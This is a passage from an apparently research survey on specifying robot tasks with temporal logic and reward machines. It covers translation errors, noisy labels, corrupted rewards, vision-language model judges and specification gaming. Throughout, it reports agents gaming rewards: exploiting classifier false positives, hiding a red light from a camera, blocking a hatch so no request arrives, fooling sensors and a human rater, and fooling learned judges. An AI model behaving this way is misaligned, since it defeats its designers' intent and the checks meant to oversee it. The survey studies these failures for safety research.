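Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that their rewards don't change which policy is best, provided that no loop in the machine gives a positive total reward and that the reward for finishing exceeds the most a run can collect without finishing. The claim can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose getting the key earns 0.1 and reaching the goal earns 1, with no discounting. One policy always gets the key but then reaches the goal only half the time, so its expected total is 0.6. Another gets the key 52% of the time and always reaches the goal when it does, so its expected total is 0.572. A learner that maximizes expected reward will choose the first policy, although the second reaches the goal more often.

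To compare models, the group also generated machines for 1,000 grid-world tasks. Larger models produced correct machines more often, but another language model judged whether they were correct.

In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) used a stricter check. They asked Gemma-4-31B to write reward machines for twelve commands, ten times each. A program then tested whether each machine accepted the same shortest sequences of labels, up to 15 steps, as one written by experts. They matched in 114 of 120 cases. The other six machines were malformed in ways a program can detect without knowing what the user meant, such as having two different transitions apply at once.

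The results depended heavily on the prompt. With the successful prompt, the model wrote a separate machine for each part of the command, and a program then combined them. When prompted to write the whole machine at once, the model failed every time on three tasks whose steps could be done in more than one order, such as "Open both the drawer and the window."

These results cover only translation, since the policies in the study learned from the experts' machines. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, supplied the labels. It was right more than 99% of the time about whether an agent stood on a red object, but only 59% of the time about whether a window was fully open, which is below the 64% it would have scored by always answering "no".

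### How often the formulas are right

Studies of translation into temporal logic report much higher error rates. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of the generated LTL formulas were well-formed, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five examples in its prompt, reached 15.4%.

*NeuroNL2LTL* also automatically checked that each formula was satisfiable and nontrivial. Overall, 86.2% of outputs passed all the checks, so at least two thirds of those were still wrong. The checks can catch nonsensical formulas but can't detect when a formula describes a different task from the one in the command.

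*LTLGuard* (2026) improved small models by restricting their output to valid grammar and adding similar examples to the prompt. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the share of formulas equivalent to the reference rose from 68.5% to 78.6%. For the weaker Mistral-7B, the share of valid formulas rose from 10% to 93%, but at most 40% had the right meaning.

In *RESTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to translate English into signal temporal logic, rewarding it for matching reference formulas in several ways. Its symbol-by-symbol agreement with the references was 68% on one dataset and 60% on another. This agreement doesn't measure how many formulas were correct, because one wrong symbol can change the meaning and two different formulas can mean the same thing. A sample of 100 outputs contained 15 errors in operators and 18 in numbers. In one of the paper's examples, an earlier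 model translated "remains less than 0.3" with "eventually" instead of "always", so a signal that fell below 0.3 only briefly would satisfy the formula.

These figures are out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because the language models in the three studies date from 2024 or earlier. The best models of late 2026 would probably do much better. The studies also used different tasks. Parac and colleagues used twelve short, carefully worded commands and described each environment in the prompt, which helps explain why a newer but fairly small model did so well in their study.

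Stronger models don't solve the problem of checking whether a translation is correct. Most of these scores depend on a reference formula, which users who need a translator don't have. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to judge meaning, because a correct translation may name its propositions differently from the reference, but the judge still compares each output with that reference.

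*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) explores ways for non-experts to check a translation. The translator explains which part of the sentence each part of the formula represents, and another program draws the formula as a timeline. Both aids depend on the reader noticing a discrepancy between the sentence and the formula, which is far from certain because people often misread formulas.

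### One command, several formulas

When a command has more than one meaning, even a perfect translator has to choose one. The training data may not show which one is intended, because two formulas can give the same result in every training scene but different results in other scenes.

Williams and colleagues describe a case of this. The command is to go next to the red chair, and the chair stands in the red room. The robot starts in another room and ends beside the chair. Two expressions pass the test of being false before and true after:

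- *near(agent, the red chair)*
- *in(agent, the red room)*

If the parser learns the second expression and someone later moves the chair to the green room, the robot will go to the red room and stop. The robot would go wrong even in the original layout, because the quickest way to satisfy that expression is to stop just inside the doorway. The parser doesn't detect this error because it checks the expression against the demonstrated end state and never computes what the robot would do.

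More demonstrations in the same layout can't rule out the wrong expression, because everywhere next to the chair is also in the red room. The chair has to be in different rooms in different scenes. If it is placed at random in one of three rooms each time, the probability that the wrong expression still fits is at most 1/3 after one scene, 1/9 after two and 1/27 after three. The results of the larger study fit this explanation: the F1 score rose from 0.71 with one pair of pictures per command to 0.75 with two and 0.82 with three.

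Sometimes the data and the formula both look right, and the ambiguity appears only when the robot acts. Williams and colleagues told a robot to get to the right of a block, expecting it to drive around. Moving the block was quicker, so the planner chose that instead, which left the robot to the right of the block. The command implies that the block stays where it is, but the expression did not require that.

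A modern language model's general knowledge would be enough to rule out a link between "next to the chair" and the colour of the room. It is less help with "fetch the box and keep off the wet floor", which could mean avoiding the wet floor only until the robot reaches the box (¬wet U box) or reaching the box and avoiding the wet floor throughout (◇box ∧ □¬wet). If every training run ends when the robot reaches the box, both formulas have the same truth value on every run, so no amount of such data can show which one was meant.

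Because both candidates are formulas, a program can search for a run on which they disagree. In the shortest, two-step run, the robot reaches the box and then touches a wet tile, which the first formula allows and the second forbids. The user only has to say whether the robot may cross the puddle on its way back, without reading either formula.

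## Errors in judging whether the goal has been reached

Even if the task is translated correctly into a formula, the reward can still be wrong because it depends on the labelling function. On a real robot, this function is a sensor or a learned classifier, and both make mistakes. An agent makes these mistakes more common than they were in testing, because it looks for states with high reward, including those that the classifier wrongly labels as successes.

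### What an optimiser does with a 1% error rate

Suppose the storeroom robot can point its camera in ten directions from each of 100 tiles, which gives 1,000 views. An engineer tests the classifier for *box* while the gripper is empty, and it reports a box in 1% of the views. The cause might be a shadow that looks like a box in the gripper every time the robot returns to that view.

Suppose a robot must eventually fetch a box, written ◇box, and gets a reward of 1 when a classifier first reports *box*, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Fetching the box takes 10 steps, so it is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Suppose also that the robot can reach 300 views within five steps, and that each has an independent 1% chance of being misclassified as *box*. The chance that at least one is misclassified is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If there is one, going to it is worth at least 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so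 the best policy goes there and never fetches the box. All of this policy's reported successes are then false, even though the classifier is right on about 99% of random views.

Reducing the error rate to 0.1% lowers the 95% figure to 26%, but it rises back to 95% if the robot can reach ten times as many views.

Noise that changes from one reading to the next is easier to deal with. If each reading has a fresh 1% chance of a false positive, a robot that stands still has an even chance of being wrongly judged to have reached the box within 69 steps. Without discounting, it is eventually judged successful with probability 1. The engineer can require three positive readings in a row, which would occur by accident about once in a million tries. This doesn't help with the shadow, which causes a false positive in all three readings.

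For □¬wet ("never get wet"), the agent can exploit missed detections instead, by walking through water that the classifier fails to detect. False alarms make this task harder to learn. A false alarm rate of 1% per step would send a reward machine to its "failed" state in 63% of 100-step runs in which the agent stayed dry.

### Goals about the world and goals about sensor readings

The 2016 agenda by Taylor and colleagues lists this problem among its eight topics, as "generalizable environmental goals". The aim is a system that pursues a goal about the state of the world, such as a sandwich being in the room, instead of a goal about its own sensory data. When the goal is a temporal logic formula, the reward depends only on what the labelling function reports, so in practice the agent's goal is about sensor readings, even though *box* is supposed to mean that the robot is holding the box.

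In an example from Taylor and colleagues, designers train a system to put food in a room and check its success with a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when food is there. The system could instead show the camera a printed picture of a sandwich, put a rock of the right weight on the scale and trick the person into pressing the button. The training data fit this strategy as well as they fit delivering food. More sensors would make deception harder, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that this approach would work for highly capable systems.

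They suggest having the system learn a compact description of each state that predicts what it would observe after various actions. The goal is then to reach a state whose description is close to that of a state known to contain a sandwich. The picture fails this test because moving the camera would reveal that it is flat. But the test fails if the system feeds itself inputs from a virtual world in which every future observation is also right. As a possible fix, they propose descriptions that can change only slowly, so that the system can't jump from "no sandwich" to "sandwich" in the step when it enters the virtual world. They offer this as a direction for research and don't test it.

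### A theory of corrupted reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put the problem into mathematical form. They add a corruption function C to an ordinary MDP. In state s, the agent observes

R̂(s) = C(s, R(s))

where R(s) is the true reward, between 0 and 1. One of their examples is a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. There C returns 1 whatever the true reward is. They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than the best policy for someone who knows the environment.

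Their first result is that no agent can do well if any corruption is possible. The proof pairs environments, much like the proof about the box on the high shelf:

1. Take any environment, and build a second one in which every true reward R(s) becomes 1 − R(s).
2. Choose the second environment's corruption function so that the observed rewards are the same in both.
3. The agent can't tell the environments apart, so it behaves identically in both. Over t steps, its two true totals add up to t, and a high total in one means a low total in the other.

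Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. For the robot in the shower, the reward for showering might be false, but so might the reward for baking cakes.

Everitt and colleagues assume that only a few states are corrupt, that high rewards are common, and that the agent can go anywhere and stay there. An agent that maximises observed reward can still stay in a corrupt state forever. So can an agent that knows about the corruption and treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best, but another environment could produce identical observations while giving that state the lowest true reward and a different state the highest. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the regret per step can reach 0.99, even if only two of them are. This is a worst case, but Everitt and colleagues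 point out that in their examples the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it cannot check a false reading against readings from other states. As one remedy, Everitt and colleagues consider agents that can also learn about a state from elsewhere, as when the robot asks someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful. If at most q states give false readings, a majority vote gives the true reward of any state that the agent can observe from more than 2q states. A single observation from a state known to give true readings is also enough.

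In the storeroom, if at most two camera positions give false readings, the majority reading from five positions that can all see the gripper shows correctly whether it holds the box. This works when the errors come from the camera's position, as with the shadow. The assumption can fail if the robot picks up an empty carton that looks like the box, because the readings from all five positions can then be wrong.

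The other remedy is quantilisation, a method that Taylor had proposed in 2016. The agent explores, lists every state whose observed reward is above a threshold, picks one of them at random and stays there. If a fraction c of states is corrupt, then with a suitable threshold the regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √c)²

This is 0.06 for c = 0.1% and 0.19 for c = 1%. But the bound assumes that high rewards are common, for example that at least half the states have a true reward of at least ½. Tasks like ◇box rarely satisfy this assumption. If the classifier reports *box* in 15 states and the robot really has the box in only five of them, a random choice among the 15 is right a third of the time.

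Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation on a grid of 25 tiles with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. With four goal tiles, Q-learning ended with an average observed reward of 0.92 but an average true reward of 0.01, because it stayed on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents had average true rewards between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. Choosing uniformly among the four goal tiles and the corrupt tile would give an average true reward of 0.72.

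With one goal tile, the averages ranged from 0.38 down to 0.05. All three thresholds should select the same two tiles and give 0.45, so the method as defined does not explain these averages.

### Training the judge on the agent's own behaviour

A classifier needs examples of failure as well as success. Taylor and colleagues observed that an optimiser tends to produce edge cases that are rare in the training set. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) presents AGILE, a method developed at DeepMind and Mila that deals with this by collecting failures from the agent.

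AGILE trains two neural networks together. The policy acts on an instruction, and the reward model uses an image of a state to estimate the probability that the state satisfies the instruction. The policy receives a reward of 1 whenever this estimate exceeds 0.5. The reward model's positive examples are instructions paired with correct goal states, and its negative examples are states that the policy has recently visited. If the policy reaches a state that the reward model wrongly scores above 0.5, that state becomes a negative example, and its score should fall.

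However, a good policy visits many states that satisfy the instruction, and the reward model learns to treat these as failures too. Its accuracy drops, and the policy then gets worse. To prevent this, Bahdanau and colleagues ranked the visited states by the reward model's own score and used only the lowest-scoring 25% as negatives. If 300 of 1,000 visited states are real successes, a reasonably accurate model ranks nearly all of them in the discarded 750. The filter also discards the most convincing false positives, which are the most informative negatives. Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledge this risk when too few negatives are kept, and recommend tuning the percentage for each task.

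Bahdanau and colleagues tested AGILE on a 5 × 5 grid where the agent moved coloured blocks to satisfy 990 instructions, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. It succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, compared with 99.9% for an agent given the true reward and an extra training task. When the filter kept more than 25% of the negatives, learning started faster but deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps. AGILE did equally well on instructions left out of the training data, although the best results required more than 100,000 example goal states.

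In the first 20 million steps, the reward model had a false-positive rate of 20–50%. This did no lasting harm, and Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that it may even have helped by giving the policy easy rewards to learn from before the reward model became stricter. The same error rate would be far more harmful in a fixed classifier, because the classifier would not improve during training.

Making all red squares immovable after training cut the policy's success rate on instructions that mentioned a red square from 98% to 52%. Further training with the reward model frozen raised it to 69.3%, so the reward model could still recognise success under the new physics.

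In a harder task, the agent had to arrange blocks into shapes such as a circle or a snake. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote no reward function for this task and judged 200 final states by eye. The agent made the right shape in 58% of episodes. Its success rate was 92% with four blocks on the grid but only 24% with eight, where the extra blocks got in the way.

### Learned rewards in new houses

A classifier that recognises a fruit bowl could still work in a new house, even though a policy that learned to find the bowl in another house might be useless there. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea in simulated houses, with commands such as "go to X" and "move X to Y". The method learned a reward function from 10 demonstrations per task. Its input was the command and images in which the simulator had already marked every object's type, which made recognising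 objects easier than with a real camera.

They compared it with a policy that learned to copy the best action in each state, and with AGILE. The table shows success rates:

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| AGILE | 18.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| Reward learned from demonstrations | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Reward learned from true reward values | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

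The learned reward carried over to new houses much better than the copied policy did. But the last two rows use an exact planner with a complete model of each new house, while the copied policy acted without planning. When Fu and colleagues replaced the planner with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error, the learned reward led to success in only 8.0% of tasks in new houses, about the same as copying, because the agent couldn't find the reward by exploring.

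Shaping based on the true value function raised this to 14.9%. With the same shaping, the reward learned from true values reached 57.5%, so exploration was not the only problem. Fu and colleagues suggest that small, spurious variations in the reward learned from demonstrations mislead an agent that hasn't yet found the large reward at the goal. A common error in the learned rewards was rewarding the agent for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down.

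### Reward machines with uncertain labels

A wrong label has lasting effects in a reward machine because it puts the machine in the wrong state, and all later labels are then processed from that state. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of tracking the machine's state when labels are unreliable. In its example, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot but can't reliably tell gold from pyrite.

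- **Trust the labels.** The robot treats any cell with at least a 50% estimated chance of gold as gold. One pyrite cell has an estimate of 60%, so the robot often digs there and goes straight to the depot.
- **Update a belief, treating errors as independent.** The robot keeps a probability for each machine state. After digging once in a cell with a 30% estimate, it has a 30% belief that it has gold. A second dig in the same cell raises this to 1 − 0.7², or 51%, and further digs raise it towards certainty. But the cell either contains gold or doesn't, so the belief should stay at 30%. In the experiments, the robot dug in the same cell over and over.
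- **Predict the machine's state from the whole history.** A model that accounts for the link between repeated readings leaves the belief at 30%. The robot then digs in several cells to improve its chances.

Two other environments produced similar behaviour. In one, a car with a forward-facing camera lost reward if it ran a red light. When it trusted its labels, it often reversed through the junction, which kept the light out of the camera's view, much as the imaginary cleaning robot closes its eyes. In the other, a cleaning robot that treated errors as independent often stayed in the hallway as it grew more confident that the kitchen was already clean.

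Predicting from the whole history did about as well as having perfect labels, and a standard learner with memory but no reward machine made little progress. However, Li, Chen and colleagues gave every agent the true rewards during training and left only the machine's state uncertain, so the experiments don't show what happens when the rewards are wrong too. The best method also needed 2,000 training episodes with true labels in most environments, and a new machine would need its own training data.

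*Prob-IRM* also learns the machine itself from noisy labels. As *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) describes, it uses the belief for reward shaping by averaging the machine states' potentials, weighted by how likely each state is. According to *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), the method performs about as well as baselines with handcrafted machines.

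The RM-VLM study by Parac and colleagues removed the true rewards as well, so the robot's reward depended on labels from the vision-language model. The robot's belief accounted for physical constraints, such as a locked drawer being unable to open, and for how often each label was wrong, which the researchers measured on a small set of trajectories with true labels.

In the simulated robot-arm environment, nearly half of the "drawer open" labels were false. When the task was to open the drawer and the window, the policy succeeded 59% of the time when it treated the labels as correct and 98% when it used the belief, the same as with perfect labels. When the task was to close and lock both, it succeeded only 53% of the time, compared with 97% with perfect labels.

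Asking the vision-language model whether the whole task was complete worked worse on all twelve tasks than using the model with a reward machine. For putting a cube in the drawer, the success rate was 2%, compared with 87% with the reward machine. The reward machine keeps track of earlier stages, so the model only has to answer simple questions about what the images show.

These policies learned from fixed recordings, so they could not discover new movements that fool the labeller. Parac and colleagues trained agents by trial and error in a grid world, but the labels were almost perfect. Their results show that a belief helps with noisy labels, but provide little evidence about whether agents learn to exploit labelling errors.

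### Vision-language models as judges of success

Many robotics groups now use vision-language models to decide whether a whole attempt succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested such models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, where guessing scores 0.50. The best models were close to perfect when success meant that an object had visibly moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts. Models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than the general-purpose models they were based on.

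Fine-tuning can work better on a narrower problem. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new episodes from one type of robot. Even this accuracy may be too low early in training, when most attempts fail. Suppose the judge is wrong about 4.8% of both successes and failures, and an untrained policy succeeds in 20 of 1,000 attempts. The judge would reward about 19 successes and 47 failures, so about 70% of the rewards would go to failures.

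Some of the errors are easy for a person to see. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics. The model gave full marks to a robot that had failed to pull out a drawer, and 2 out of 5 to one that had succeeded. It also gave full marks for placing a toy monkey on a towel when the robot was still holding the toy in the air. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that paraphrasing an instruction can change the reward for the same trajectory.

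Robots exploit such errors during training. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained on a nut-assembly task with a vision-language model as its only source of reward. The reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found the same pattern when GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the rewards. These models failed mostly because the robot learned behaviour that looked like progress but didn't solve the task, such as moving an object close to its target. The paper's own specialised model more often failed by giving rewards too flat or noisy to learn from. This failure is safer because it leaves the robot untrained instead of training it to do the wrong thing. Stronger general models have since appeared and may be harder to exploit.

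A stricter threshold helps somewhat. *VLAW* (2026) found that its judge accepted too many failed attempts when it answered only yes or no. Counting an attempt as a success only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these false positives. However, the stricter threshold may also reject more real successes, and a policy can still learn to produce failed attempts that score above it.

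Better training data could help too, but examples of failure are scarce. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia et al., 2025) created more by altering successful trajectories. These should teach a judge to recognise near misses, but a policy trained against the judge may find failures that look nothing like an altered success. Recorded videos may not include such failures either, so *CriticHack* (2026) provides a more relevant test by evaluating visual rewards while a robot's policy is optimising them.

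## When the specification is satisfied and the intention is not

Even with perfect labels, a robot can satisfy its formula on every run and still do something its designer never wanted. DeepMind (2020) calls this specification gaming, where an agent exploits a loophole in the specification instead of achieving the intended outcome. The fault lies in the designer's specification, not in the learning algorithm.

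Gaming is possible whenever a run can satisfy the formula φ without being acceptable to the designer. Such runs may be rare among all possible runs, but an agent that maximises the probability of satisfying φ will favour them if they are the most reliable way to satisfy it.

### Preventing the request instead of answering it

Suppose the storeroom has a hatch where customers ring a bell, and the robot has to answer every request:

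□(request ⇒ ◇answer)

An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so a run without any requests satisfies this formula whatever else happens. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction.

If 20 customers ring each day and the robot answers each one with probability 0.95, it answers all of them with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. A robot that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula will instead park in front of the hatch so that nobody can reach the bell, which satisfies the formula with probability 1.

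The designer could add ◇request, so that a day without requests no longer satisfies the specification. But if the robot can reach the bell, it can ring the bell once, answer its own request and then block the hatch, a strategy that succeeds with probability 0.95. Adding □¬blocked prevents this, but the robot might still disconnect the bell. The office robot's rule □(busy ⇒ ¬C) has a similar loophole, since a robot that kept people out of the conference room could drive through it at any time.

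A program can detect empty satisfaction by replacing part of the formula with "false" and checking the run again. On a day without requests, □(request ⇒ false) is also true, so answering played no part in satisfying the original formula. If one request came and was answered, the altered formula is false, so the satisfaction was not empty. The check gives the same result whether a day had no requests because nobody came or because the robot blocked the hatch.

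A software specification can also pass an automatic checker while verifying nothing. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models translate English into TLA+, a language for describing computer systems, and one of its research questions is how often this happens. To separate these cases from meaningful passes, it uses a measure based on small deliberate changes, called mutations. If changes that ought to matter never affect the result, the specification probably rules out very little.

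### Leaving out a condition

Suppose the task is ◇box ∧ □¬wet, and a stack of glassware stands between the robot and the box. The robot can go around the glassware or drive through it. Both routes produce a series of empty label sets followed by {box}, so both satisfy the formula. If driving through succeeds 99.5% of the time and going around succeeds 99% of the time, the robot drives through, however much glass it breaks, because the formula has no proposition for glass.

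The designer can add a proposition *broken* and the condition □¬broken, along with a classifier that recognises broken glass. Every other side effect needs its own proposition, unless the designer writes a general rule such as "leave everything except the box as it was". That rule would also forbid harmless changes, such as opening a door or moving an empty crate.

Ordinary reward functions also omit conditions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a policy with it and revises the reward after seeing the result. In one simulated care task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. The resulting policy scored well on the reference reward, the benchmark supplied with the environment, but at one point the robot pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300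 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a separate reward for human preferences, so at least part of the missing condition could be written down.

### Leaving a choice open

A designer who wants the robot to bring the box to the door might write

◇box ∧ ◇door

If the robot starts at the door, ◇door is true from the first step, so the robot can satisfy the formula by picking up the box and stopping where it is. It could also carry the box back to the door, but the formula doesn't require this, and a planner that ends the run on success will never do it. The designer should have written ◇(box ∧ ◇door). The robot that moved the block instead of driving around it had a similar choice and took the quicker option.

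Unwanted behaviour is harder to rule out when the designer can't easily say what is wrong with it. In the reward-design study, two of the researchers watched videos of simulated humanoid robots that had to walk or crawl. Nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the two researchers judged all nine unnatural. Some of the robots flailed wildly. The researchers then programmed two behaviours by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place. These earned comparable rewards, so the reference rewards were at fault, and the unnatural behaviour was not just an odd result of training.

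Two raters from the research team are a small and possibly biased sample. Across all the robots, they also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about task completion (0.83). But they gave the humanoids the lowest possible naturalness score in 70 of 73 ratings.

### Does a formal reward prevent reward hacking?

Li and colleagues (2016) present temporal logic rewards as an answer to reward hacking, which they describe as the problem of accurately incorporating complex specifications into reward functions. They argue that a policy can maximise a handmade reward without satisfying the specification, as when an office robot makes messes so that it can clean them up.

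Deriving the reward from a formula solves much of this problem. A run with positive robustness satisfies the formula, whereas a high score on a handmade reward doesn't guarantee that. Average robustness over many runs can still mislead the learner.

A formula also removes the incentive to make extra messes, because it is either true or false of the whole run, so the run is scored only once. Using a formal language is not enough to remove this incentive. A reward machine that gives a reward of 1 whenever the office changes from dirty to clean is also a formal specification, but it rewards the robot for repeatedly spilling and mopping.

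Removing the incentive to make messes doesn't make the formula match the intention. The instruction "clean up every mess" can be written □(mess ⇒ ◇clean). A robot that cleans up after people satisfies this formula, and so does one that spills and mops all day. A robot that prevents messes by locking everyone out of the office also satisfies it, probably more reliably than the other two.

The blocked hatch and the locked office are both reward hacking in Amodei and colleagues' broader sense, because the agent maximises a formal objective, the formula, but defeats its purpose. Even a perfect translation from formula to reward can't prevent this, because the reward will have the same loophole as the formula.

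In their 2025 survey, Manganaris and colleagues still contrast the reward hacking that can result from ordinary rewards with the "strict conformance to intended behaviors" that formal methods promise. They also acknowledge that behaving "as desired" is ambiguous, and treat a formal model as the first step towards removing the ambiguity. A formal method can establish only that a policy conforms to the formula, but whether the policy also conforms to the intention depends on how well someone wrote and checked the formula.

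### Mistakes in writing formulas

Two of the researchers behind *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) became interested in such mistakes at a talk about robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed. The group first collected questions from a class of 90 students, then gave a selection to three other groups. These were 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who had some experience with LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The table shows the share of wrong answers:

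| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

The sentences were short and concerned things like three coloured lights, so longer specifications would probably be harder to write.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always", which the first group of students did in 47 of their 285 formulas. For example, the correct formula for "whenever the alarm sounds, go to the door" is □(alarm ⇒ ◇door). Without "always", it becomes alarm ⇒ ◇door, which applies only to the first step. If the alarm is silent at that step, the formula is true whatever the robot does later. The designer has accidentally created a case of empty satisfaction, without the robot exploiting anything.

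People also misread "until". About half of the first group, and nine of the 11 students who thought aloud, treated φ U ψ as if ψ never had to come true. Under this reading, a robot can satisfy ¬wet U box by staying dry and never fetching the box. Others believe that φ must become false as soon as ψ becomes true. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues use this second misreading as an early example in their later work on LTL misconceptions, *Eventually, Understanding* (2026).

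Some errors may reflect ambiguous English rather than a poor grasp of logic. In the first group, 18 formulas matched a reasonable but unintended reading, such as taking "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light must first be off.

In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later tested four more groups, one of them twice. The first three in the table answered questions about finite runs, the kind most robot learning uses. "Judging a run" means deciding whether a run satisfies a given formula.

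| Group | Writing a formula | Explaining a formula | Judging a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 trained students, 2023 | 21% wrong | 16% wrong | 2% wrong |
| 18 trained students, 2024 | 25% | 16% | 3% |
| 24 people from a research symposium on the logic | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| 31 beginners with only a textbook | 66% | 48% | 27% |
| The same class after a lecture, 24 people | 63% | 39% | 20% |

The symposium group received no lesson beforehand and initially had only 15 minutes, so they were not necessarily worse at logic than the students. The beginners' second test was harder than their first, so their scores may understate what they learned from the lecture. In every group, though, people made the most mistakes when writing formulas and the fewest when judging individual runs.

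### Mistakes in checking them

If a program or a colleague writes the formula, the designer still has to decide whether it is right. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, to do this for a simulated game of capture the flag. Each person saw 30 maps, each with a signal temporal logic specification that constrained the blue team's movements. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

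The average score was 45%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were not the main difficulty. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were equally confident whether their answers were right or wrong.

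Participants also tended to approve specifications. They were usually right about sound specifications, but wrong more often than right about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people found one winning plan and stopped looking. This is a serious weakness when checking for loopholes, because a loophole is a plan that meets the specification but still loses.

Most participants had learned the rules and the notation during the experiment, and a designer who knew a robot well might do better. However, there was already little evidence that people can read formal specifications. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that claimed this kind of interpretability, and none had tested it on anyone besides its own authors.

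Programmers have similar trouble with specifications written as code. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers ten short functions each. Every function came with an assertion from a language model about what the function should return. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

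One assertion in the paper concerns a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The assertion requires a close pair to exist if the function returns "true" but requires nothing if it returns "false", so a function that always returned "false" would pass, which is another case of empty satisfaction. The assertion also ignores pairs of equal numbers, even though the distance between them is zero.

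At these accuracy rates, human review would catch only about half of the mistakes. If a model writes 100 assertions and 20 are wrong, reviewers would approve about 59 of the correct ones and reject about 21, but they would also approve about 10 of the wrong ones. The share of wrong assertions would fall only from 20% to about 15% among the approved assertions.

Plain-English comments did not help overall. Inaccurate or incomplete comments led to lower accuracy than good ones, and raised confidence from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* proposes explanations to help non-experts, but a language model writes them and can get them wrong, so these results are discouraging for that proposal.

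### Tuning numbers by trial and error

People also make mistakes when they write the reward by hand instead. In the hungry-and-thirsty grid world, the experts wrote some rewards that misstated the task, and they often fitted their rewards too closely to one learning algorithm, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting.

They first showed that it can happen without human involvement. They trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did the task. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With one reward function, agents scored at least four times as high at 0.8 as at 0.99.

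In the study with experts, 22 people tried several reward functions and submitted one that was correct in at least the easier layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had earlier tried a reward function that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, the earlier function led to a total score of about 138,000 with one algorithm, and the submitted function led to about 1,000. Of all 30 experts, 97% added intermediate rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain task reward.

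The layout also mattered. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the experts' rewards led to the correct optimal policy, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

Trial and error is also common outside such experiments. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers how they had designed the rewards in their published driving studies. All eight who described their process had used trial and error. Only one of the ten papers it examined gave the full reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step length. Readers of the other nine could not have checked the task specification without contacting the authors.

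The 53% of experts who wrote incorrect rewards can't fairly be compared with the 28% of researchers' formulas that were wrong. The 53% is a share of people, each of whom had an hour to design a reward for a whole task, while the 28% is a share of answers about single sentences. A fair test would have the same people specify the same tasks in both ways, which neither study did. The evidence does show one advantage of formulas, which is that changing the learning algorithm can't change which runs satisfy them.

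### Tests and proof checkers as rewards

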